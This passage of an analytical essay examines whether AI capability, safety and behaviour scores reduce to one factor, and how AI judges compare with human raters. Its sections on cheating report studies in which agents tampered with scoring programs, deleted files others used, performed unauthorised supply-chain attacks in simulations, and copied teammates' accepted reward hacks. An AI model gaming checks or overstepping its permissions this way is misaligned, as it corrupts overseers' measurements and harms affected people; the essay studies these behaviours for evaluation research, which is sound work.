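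With so few tasks, a 17-point gap is uncertain. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be 25 / √11 = 7.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34. With only one attempt per task, we also can't distinguish a lasting difference between the models from luck.

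Even if the gap is real, a profile of benchmark scores might not have predicted it, because the work may require abilities that no benchmark in the index measures. To credit the residual dimensions, one would have to predict the gap from the two models' profiles beforehand.

The profiles differ in a way that seems to persist. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and sets a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but trails by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A different organisation found a similar weakness in the next version of the model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of professional work but describe it as bad at software engineering.

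It is less clear that this profile predicts success at work. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, although Mantell and Stewart put Astra ahead on the overall index, 169 to 166. Fable's strength in software might have offset its lower general level, but a single tie has many other possible explanations.

Fable's and Astra's work scores also diverged between the two rounds. Fable's index score rose to 174 with version 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its work score rose from 65% to 82%. Astra's index score also rose, staying about level with Fable's, but its work score stayed at 65%. The two rounds may not have been equally hard, which would make this difference less striking. Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do, and it had already dropped one that asked for a basic chart.

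Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks, written with help from 14 specialist partners, in 11 fields including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these tasks, but Fable 5.2 was well ahead of it on Epoch AI's. How these models rank on "real work" therefore depends on the kind of work. A research organisation and a chip designer might reasonably choose different models, and a tie on the overall index would not help either of them choose.

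A proper test would predict work scores from the overall index alone, then add the scores for mathematics and software engineering and check whether predictions improve for models left out of the fitting. Six models are far too few for this, since even a simple correlation between an index and work scores would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. If profiles improved predictions of work as much as they improved predictions of Zhu's hidden benchmarks, researchers would need roughly 40 to 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. People would also have to grade each model's work on the same tasks.

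## Do safety and behaviour scores follow the general factor?

Benchmarks of coding or science measure what a model can do. Buyers and regulators also want to know how it will behave, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or cheats when a task is hard. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not of specific capabilities.

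Propensities can still rise with capability. A more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised harmful request, and the developers with the largest budgets may also spend the most on safety training. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with a capability score, the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks. Some safety benchmarks largely tracked capability and others did not. Scores on a safety benchmark that closely tracks capability will improve as models become more capable, even if nobody has worked on safety.

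A summary score can hide a safety score that doesn't track capability. Suppose we add a safety test to the six-attribute example, and its scores are unrelated to the coding and writing scores. The first principal component gives the safety test a weight of zero. Parallel analysis would also discard the separate safety component, because its eigenvalue is only 1. The plain average of all seven tests correlates at 0.98 with the average of the original six, but at only 0.20 with safety. If scores are normally distributed, the seven-test average ranks the less safe of two randomly chosen systems higher about 44% of the time.

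### Is refusal a single attribute?

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five broadly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether that tendency is a single attribute. Three of the four benchmarks had too little variation to be useful, because models passed 92–94% of the questions on average. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, so they analysed 398 of its questions across 81 models, the newest from late 2025.

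HarmBench sorts its questions in two ways. By response type, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. By content, the questions fall into seven areas, one of which is again copyright. Two language models graded every answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. (Both graders are also among the 81 models, so they graded their own answers.)

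Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used them to predict whether each hidden answer was a pass. They repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was log-loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the actual result. The last column below converts log-loss back into a typical probability.

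| Statistical model | Abilities | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate only | 0 | 0.634 | 53% |
| Best single-ability model | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, no groups specified | 3 | 0.284 | 75% |
| One ability for each response type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One ability for each content area | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

(The first row follows from the 67% pass rate.) One ability and differences in question difficulty account for most of the improvement over the overall pass rate. But separate abilities for the response types did better than the best single-ability model in all five splits, which is good evidence against a single attribute. The hidden answers came from models whose other answers were in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well these abilities would predict a new model's behaviour.

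Stewart and colleagues also report a log-loss of 0.470 for a single-ability model that lets questions differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. That figure probably exaggerates the case against a single ability, because the fitting procedure seems to have missed good values for this model. A simpler model that gives every question the same discrimination is a special case of it, yet the simpler model predicted better (0.330) and even fitted the training answers better. Using three abilities instead of one in the simpler model lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263, so the results still favour more than one ability.

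Stewart and colleagues also compared the real eigenvalues with those of random pass/fail tables that had the same pass rates, and several exceeded the threshold. This is weaker evidence than the predictions, because the random tables include no effect of ability and uneven difficulty can look like an extra dimension in pass/fail data.

### What the seven content areas add

The seven content areas predict almost no better than the three response types. Log-loss differs by 0.003, half the standard deviation across splits, and the model with three abilities scores better on both of the usual criteria that penalise extra parameters. Knowing what a harmful request is about therefore adds little to knowing how the request is presented and whether it asks for copyrighted text.

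Copyright is the clearest exception to a general tendency to refuse:

| Pair of response types | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|
| Direct requests and requests in context | 0.785 |
| Copyright and the other two types | 0.451 and 0.603 |

The first principal component of these three abilities would explain about 75% of their variance, close to the 79% that Zhu found for capability benchmarks. HarmBench therefore has a strong general tendency and a residual dimension that improves prediction.

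Stewart and colleagues removed the 100 copyright questions to test whether copyright was the only reason for the extra abilities. Separate abilities for direct requests and requests in context still predicted results better than a single ability, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The gain appeared in every split, but it raised the typical probability given to the actual result by only about one percentage point, so most of the practical case for separate scores comes from copyright.

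Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on what a model memorised in training, while refusing a dangerous request depends on whether the model classifies the request as harmful. If so, a model could do well on the copyright questions because it has memorised little, without being cautious.

The overall score combines the copyright questions with the others. A model that passes 90% of the other questions and 30% of the copyright questions scores 75% overall, the same as a model that passes 75% of both. A publisher worried about lawsuits should choose the second model, while a school worried about dangerous advice should choose the first.

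Comparisons between developers can mislead in the same way. If refusal were a single attribute, OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal overall refusal ability should pass any given question equally often. In the main test, they differed on 13 of the 398 questions. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their ability within each response type, they differed on only one. The developers' models may therefore have different profiles across response types, which the overall score hides. However, the ability estimates come from the same questions, so matching within a type can also remove real differences between developers. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related.

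Models available only through their developers' services passed 78% of the questions on average, compared with 51% for models with downloadable weights. Differences in capability or safety training could explain the gap, but the audit had no capability score to separate the two explanations.

### Working style and task success

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of behaviour, how AI agents carry out tasks. An agent is a model that completes a task over many steps, usually with software tools. They selected 27,803 records of agents at work from 345,667 that had been publicly released. The selected records cover 80 models and 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, research and office work.

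A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, such as planning, analysing or executing. Zhao and colleagues turned the labels into 211 measures, including how often planning follows an evaluation. A word-counting program supplied another 107 measures of the agents' language. After adjusting for the task and for the software that connects each model to its tools, they kept a measure only if it met three conditions:

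- Random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task gave similar results (a reliability of at least 0.7).
- Differences between models carried over to other kinds of task (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- Differences between models accounted for at least 10% of the variance.

Only 79 of the 318 measures passed. Parallel analysis found two factors in the 31 measures of action and four in the 48 measures of language:

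| Factor | What a high scorer does | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at almost every step | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has seen before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
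| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

None of the six factors measures harm, and their names can mislead. A "responsible" model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, which is not evidence that it behaves responsibly.

Working style is mostly separate from success. Even planfulness, the factor most closely related to success, explains only 14% of the variance in it. The true relationship could be stronger, because Zhao and colleagues balanced successful and failed runs when they drew their sample, which would shrink the differences in success between models if they calculated success from that sample. It could also be weaker, because newer models are both more planful and, presumably, more successful. If success correlated at 0.6 with release date,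 the correlation between planfulness and success would fall from 0.38 to 0.18 among models of the same age.

### A dominant factor that isn't ability

Zhao and colleagues rotated the factors to be uncorrelated, which can hide a dominant factor, as it did with Maimon and colleagues' eight skills. Undoing the rotation for the action measures, using the published loadings, gives a first factor that accounts for 89% of their common variance and a second that accounts for 11%. Measures of planning and analysis load positively on the first factor, while measures of simply executing commands or retrieving information load negatively. The first factor therefore seems to reflect how much thinking an agent puts into words as it works.

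This factor is about as dominant as the main factors in capability benchmarks, but it does not measure general ability. If planful and deliberate scores are uncorrelated, it correlates at about 0.32 with task success. The much smaller second factor, which contrasts planning with analysis, correlates at about 0.21 with success. With 80 models, the second correlation could be due to chance, but a factor's share of the variance is still a poor guide to how well it predicts success.

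The general factor is also dominant partly because many of the 31 measures count the same behaviour in different ways. For example, an agent that plans at most steps will have a high share of planning in the early, middle and late parts of its runs, and most of its other actions will be followed by planning.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. Both action factors reappeared every time, with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings. The language factors were less stable. Their number ranged from three to six, and the absolutist factor changed most, with a similarity of 0.61 when software engineering was left out. As with Maimon and colleagues' checks, the models were largely the same each time.

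Errors in labelling are a bigger concern for the action factors. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the language model was low, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the person found planning in 11 and reasoning in 8. These two behaviours define the action factors. If the language model mistakes a certain style of writing for planning, the factors could be stable and still not measure planning. The language factors avoid this problem because they come from word counts.

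Asking the models about themselves is a poor alternative. Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire, and the correlations averaged only 0.11 in absolute value. For example, models that described themselves as extraverted were hardly more energetic in their work (a correlation of 0.07).

### Cheating on tasks

Cheating is closer to what people usually mean by safety. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, the cheating was not related to how capable a model was.

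The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. On the cheating benchmark, 20 models do ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

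| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index, but Fable's cheating rate is five times as high. That difference of 3.3 percentage points could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same cheating rate as Fable, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable's interval is similar and Astra's rate reflects about one cheating run in 125, the interval for the difference is roughly −0.3 to 7 points. The gap in cheating rate between either model and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

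A summary score could make Fable and Astra look almost identical on cheating. They differ by 3.3 points, which is 0.14 standard deviations, because the standard deviation across the nine models in the table is 23 points. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, the gap is 1.1 standard deviations. A company that runs a thousand unsupervised tasks might prefer the logarithmic scale, since it would expect about 8 incidents with one model and 41 with the other.

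OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates, but rates vary widely among models from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If developers have recently begun training their models not to cheat, newer models will be more capable and also cheat less. Cheating would then correlate negatively with capability across generations, even if greater capability did nothing to reduce cheating.

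### Do different safety tests agree?

Three of the models in Gray Swan's newest reports have published results for cheating and for two tests of misuse safeguards, which measure how often an attacker gets dangerous help in a single attempt:

| Model | Cheating | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

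The models rank in the same order on all three tests, as we would expect if there were a general safety factor. But the two misuse tests are very similar, and two of the three models come from the same developer, so the agreement is little more than one comparison between OpenAI and Google. That comparison changes on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this, according to Faisal. A company whose agents read email from strangers might therefore choose a different model from a company worried about cheating.

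Results for one kind of misconduct may not carry over to another, even within a model family. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions during simulated security tests more often than two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Running both tests on both versions would distinguish between these explanations.

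### Cheating that raises capability scores

Cheating can also inflate capability scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If two models can each solve 30% of the tasks without cheating, and one passes another 20% by cheating, it will appear much more capable. Across many models, cheating would then correlate with measured capability even if it did not correlate with real ability. A study of this correlation therefore needs to exclude passes obtained by cheating from the capability scores.

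The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would count as failure. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions meant to prevent it. A ranking of models by how often they cheat may therefore depend on the prompt.

The behaviour of other agents can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that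 had seen an empty record.

These averages don't show whether the models' ranking stayed the same across conditions. If every model cheats more when a teammate cheats but the ranking stays the same, a test of single agents still identifies the safest model for a team. If the ranking changes, cheating alone and cheating in a team are separate attributes, and a buyer who plans to use teams needs a test with teams. Comparing each model's results across conditions in Vaid's experiments could help answer this, though six models would give only a rough answer.

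### Expert grades for AI developers

Some scorecards grade companies instead of models. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, human experts grade AI developers in several domains. Such grades might have a general factor because companies that are careful in one domain tend to be careful in the others, or because of a halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a company influences each grade.

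With only eight companies, any correlation between domains is very uncertain. A correlation of 0.6, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. One outlier can also create a correlation. If seven companies' grades in two domains are uncorrelated, and the eighth company is three standard deviations below their average in both, the correlation across all eight is 0.57.

Adding more domains would not solve this, because it would add grades but no companies. Publishing each expert's grades separately would help with halo by letting analysts compare domains across experts, as researchers have done with supervisors' ratings.

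## Do AI judges separate attributes as well as human experts do?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use AI judges instead. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) made about 110,000 requests to twelve AI judges for roughly $460. Halo can affect AI judges as well as people, and both merge some criteria. Sunkavalli's study is the closest comparison of the two, and it gave opposite results under two different analyses.

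A judge can agree closely with experts on every criterion without separating the criteria. Suppose overall writing ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each trait of learners' essays, and the other 20% is specific to that trait. A judge that gave each learner's overall ability as the score for every trait would correlate at √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the true score on each one, but its scores would contain no information about what each learner is best at. For this reason, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, propose comparing each trait with the rest of the same learner's profile, which removes the overall level from the comparison.

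### Five criteria in one reply

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people put to chatbots. An AI judge compares each system's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had the judge compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, the judge wrote a short justification and a verdict on a five-step scale for each criterion, then considered how much each criterion should count for that task and gave an overall verdict.

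The scores could merge for several reasons. What a language model has already written affects what it writes next, so once the judge has praised an answer's correctness, that praise can influence its verdict on completeness. The definitions also overlap. In this prompt, correctness includes following instructions about style and formatting, and sentences beginning "Short answers typically score higher" appear under both correctness and conciseness, with different endings. Some of the correlation may also be real, since a system that gets its facts right probably leaves less out. Feuer and colleagues told the judge not to mix criteria, but an instruction can't remove real correlations, and it may not remove those caused by earlier output or overlapping definitions.

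Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, all old by now: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the four judges was above 0.93. They call this factor collapse and conclude that the benchmark comes close to measuring a single thing.

However, these correlations are across systems, so they can be high even if a judge separates the criteria well within each answer. The systems ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a 2023 version of GPT-4. A range this wide probably raises correlations between criteria, as it does between benchmarks.

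Averaging over questions strengthens the correlations further. Suppose differences between systems account for only 5% of the variance in each single score, those differences are identical for correctness and style, and everything else is unrelated. In single answers, correctness and style then correlate at 0.05. Averaged over 500 questions, they correlate at

500 × 0.05 / (500 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.96

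There was no human baseline either. Experts reading the same answers might have ranked the systems in nearly the same order on every criterion.

### How much of the verdict do the criteria explain?

Feuer and colleagues also predicted each judge's overall verdict from its own five scores, using an equation that allowed for curves and interactions. These are the shares of variance that the equation left unexplained:

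| Judge | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

They take a large unexplained share as a sign that the judge departs from its own marking scheme. But they had told the judge to weigh the criteria differently for each task, while the equation uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the tasks and entirely on style for the rest. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the equation leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, even though every verdict follows from the criteria.

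This objection is weaker when the criteria correlate. At a correlation of 0.8 between correctness and style, the same judge would leave only 10% unexplained. Task-by-task weighting might therefore account for much of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but hardly for DeepSeek's 90%. DeepSeek-R1-32B also gave no readable score in 13–17% of cases in the two settings without reasoning, and Feuer and colleagues recorded these cases as ties.

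The unexplained variance almost disappears once the benchmark converts verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarise each system's wins and losses in one number. The five criteria then explain 99.8% of the variance in the overall rating, or 100% if the equation also allows for curves and interactions. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency, and the 99.8% figure supports this. The 100% figure adds little, because an equation with twenty terms would perfectly fit any ratings of only about eleven systems.

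### Correctness, completeness and style in single judgments

The same group analysed individual judgments in an earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). They collected 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on Arena-Hard Auto, using the same five criteria, and extracted three factors that together explained 64% of the variance.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
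|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Share of total variance | 41% | 12% | 11% |

The number of factors means little here, because a three-factor model has twelve free loadings and five criteria have only ten correlations. The model could therefore reproduce almost any set of scores. For the same reason, we can estimate the correlations from the loadings with some confidence. For each pair of criteria, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. Correctness and completeness correlate at about 0.85, correctness and style at 0.81, and completeness and style at 0.90. Conciseness correlates at −0.28 with completeness and −0.29 with style, and no correlation involving safety is above 0.18.

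GPT-4o therefore merged three of the five criteria and kept the other two separate. The average of all ten correlations is 0.24, the same as for the footballers' attributes, but here it combines three very high values with seven low or negative ones. Halo would have raised all ten, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The negative correlations make sense because a more complete answer is usually longer. Safety is probably separate because few of the questions raise a safety issue, so the judge has little to compare.

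Without human scores for the same answers, we can't tell whether 0.85 is too high. But at that level, a user who mainly needs accurate answers would learn almost as much from the completeness score as from the correctness score.

Safety also shows how much the level of analysis matters. It was nearly unrelated to the other criteria in single judgments. When the group averaged scores by system, using a panel of four judges, safety correlated at 0.73 with the overall score:

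| Criterion | Correlation with overall score, across systems |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that AI judges give style more weight than substance. They tested this by altering the answers of the top-scoring system. Making the answers sarcastic lowered its score by 96% and shortening them lowered it by 63%, but changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. But the changes differed in size. Sarcasm affected every sentence, while the published example of a wrong answer reverses a single recommendation in a page of otherwise sound advice.

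People may have priorities similar to those of AI judges. Across eight leading systems, scores from Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, but at only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. An AI judge that merges style with quality may be imitating people quite well, which would make it good at predicting popularity but a poor substitute for an expert.

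### People and AI judges on the same summaries

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of human experts, a comparison that Arena-Hard lacks. Both had scored the news summaries in the SummEval dataset for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Most of the correlations between criteria were considerably higher in GPT-3.5's scores than in the experts'. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one, as happened with fluency and relevance. The researchers also found similar problems with GPT-4 and with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging.

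Random error could account for part of the difference, because it weakens correlations and averaging the GPT-3.5 scores over several replies removed much of it. If fluency and relevance truly correlate at 0.6, two scores that each have a reliability of 0.9 will correlate at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while two that each have a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at 0.30. A consistent judge's scores can therefore correlate more strongly than those of inconsistent experts, even if the judge confuses the criteria no more than the experts do.

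The written explanations are harder to dismiss. When Hu and colleagues read what GPT-3.5 wrote while scoring one criterion, they found comments about others.

They also ran an experiment that does not depend on correlations. They damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each meant to affect one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. For example, spelling mistakes should lower the scores for grammar and fluency, but not the score for agreement with the source. Changing "Josh will call Brian" to "Josh will not call Brian" should lower the score for agreement with the source, but not the scores for grammar and fluency. Human annotators checked these expected effects. If the judge lowers a score that should have stayed the same, a real correlation between the qualities can't explain it, because only one quality changed. Even GPT-4 lowered scores for criteria that the damage should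 not have affected.

The remaining weakness is in how the texts were damaged. GPT-4 wrote the altered versions, following examples, and some alterations are hard to confine to one criterion. For example, one test of simplicity replaces "talk" with "interflow", which is also bad English. People checked the texts, but the comparison would be fuller if experts had scored all the damaged versions under the same conditions as the AI judges.

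### Residual halo in essay marking

Sunkavalli made the closest comparison with trained raters. Twelve AI judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, each three times. The essays comprised 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored on five competencies, and 1,400 English essays from an American collection. One judge scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access before the English ones were scored. Two trained people had marked every English essay and had given separate trait scores on two of the four English tasks.

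A good essay deserves high marks on most competencies, so a plain correlation between competencies mixes halo with real ability. Sunkavalli therefore used residual halo, which is calculated in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one to get a residual.
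3. For each rater, correlate the residuals for every pair of competencies and average the results.

Suppose the model predicts 120 points on each competency for two essays. If a judge gives the first essay 160 on every competency and the second 80, its residuals rise and fall together, which is high residual halo. If it instead gives the first essay 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, the grammar residual is positive and the argument residual is negative.

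Sunkavalli's first comparison, planned before data collection, was between the judges' scores on the Portuguese essays and the trained raters' scores on the English ones. Because the essays, traits and languages all differed, Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, and analyzed both groups' scores in one statistical model for each task.

| Comparison | AI judges | Trained raters |
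|---|---|---|
| Planned, different essays | Mean 0.26, range 0.15–0.49 | 0.00–0.07 on one task, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, first task | Median 0.19, range 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second task | Median 0.37, range 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the planned comparison, AI judges seemed to have more halo than people. The plan required a gap of more than 0.10 over the human average of 0.148, and the judges narrowly met it with a gap of 0.116. When judges and people rated the same essays, the judges had less halo. No judge had more halo than the worse of the two people on either task.

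Sunkavalli calls the matter unresolved rather than declaring the judges better. Sunkavalli had not planned the second comparison and ran it after a reviewer questioned the result of the first. If the first had favoured the judges, perhaps nobody would have asked for a second. The measure is also unstable. Adding the AI judges to the statistical model raised the values for the same people, with the same marks, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59.

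This is probably because the model estimates each essay's quality from the scores of the raters included in it. With only two raters, each rater's scores make up half of the estimate, so the estimate absorbs much of their overall impression of the essay and less of it remains in the residuals. Suppose each of four trait scores is the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's overall impression and a separate error for each trait, and that impression and error have equal variance. If the model estimates quality as a plain average of all the scores, residual halo is 0.27 with two raters and 0.47 with thirteen, even though the raters mark in the same way in both cases.

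The joint model may also be unfair to the human raters. Eleven of its thirteen raters were AI judges, so its estimate of quality was mostly an AI consensus. If the AI judges share an impression of an essay, the model treats that impression as the essay's quality, and a person who disagrees with it on every trait appears to have halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that AI judges tend to agree with one another more than with human labels. A fairer version would estimate quality from experts who were not part of the comparison.

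The raw correlations do not suggest a large difference either. On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation between the five competencies was 0.64 in the human marks and ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the AI judges. However, the human marks came from online correction services that did not identify the markers.

### Choosing a judge

Differences among AI judges are clearer than the difference between judges and people. On the Portuguese essays, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a residual halo of 0.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.15. Their total scores agreed almost equally well with the human totals, at 0.50 and 0.51. An evaluator who chose a judge by this agreement alone would miss that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives much more distinct marks for each competency.

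The judges also differed in severity, with average totals up to 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, their averages were spread over 15–33% of the scale, while those of the two trained people differed by about 1%. A constant difference in severity does not affect correlations within one judge's scores. But if several judges mark different essays and an analyst pools the results, essays marked by a lenient judge will score higher on every trait, and the traits will appear more closely related than they are.

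Replacing a judge with a newer version can have the same effect. The average total fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If an analyst combined marks from both versions, the change of judge would create part of what looked like a general factor in the essays.

### One criterion per call

The simplest remedy is to have the judge rate each criterion in a separate request, so that it never sees its earlier verdicts. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges.

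This does not yet show that the separate scores are more accurate. Separate requests might also add unrelated random error to each score, which would weaken the correlations. Adding about as much random variance as the residuals already had would cut a correlation of 0.31 to 0.16, even if the judge separated the competencies no better than before. The test Bannò, Knill and Gales propose would distinguish the two explanations. If separate requests help the judge separate the competencies, the differences between its competency scores within each essay should be closer to those in the experts' scores.

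Feuer and colleagues tried the same remedy on Arena-Hard Auto, using separate requests to score correctness, conciseness and style. The systems' scores changed dramatically, but their rankings stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that asking for all the scores at once did not cause the high correlations.

The two results are compatible. If the ranking on each criterion stays the same, the rank correlations between criteria must also stay the same, even if scores within single answers change. Separate requests may therefore help a teacher tell one student what to work on, but may make little difference to a leaderboard that averages 500 answers.

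Scoring each attribute in a separate request also leaves some causes of merging in place. A judge that scores only correctness still reads the whole answer, including its style. The judges in Hu and colleagues' experiment scored one criterion at a time and still confused criteria. Separate requests don't help either if the definitions overlap.

According to Rao and Callison-Burch, scoring each criterion in a separate request multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria but raises the cost by much less. They ran AI judges with separate requests and with one request for all criteria, using the same answers and identical descriptions of the criteria, and they had human labels for every answer. Anyone with those scores could calculate the correlations between criteria under each method and see which method comes closer to the correlations in the human labels.

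### Where AI judges and people agree least

A judge can separate two attributes and still measure one of them badly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared how 151 members of the public and three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated five behaviours in AI systems' answers. Across 300 answers that both groups rated, the public and the AI judges agreed least on deference (leaving judgement to the user), with a correlation of 0.14, and most on guardedness (caution and refusal), with a correlation of 0.60.

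People also disagreed with one another about deference:

| Behaviour | Reliability of the human ratings | Average correlation between two AI judges | Human–AI correlation, averaged by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

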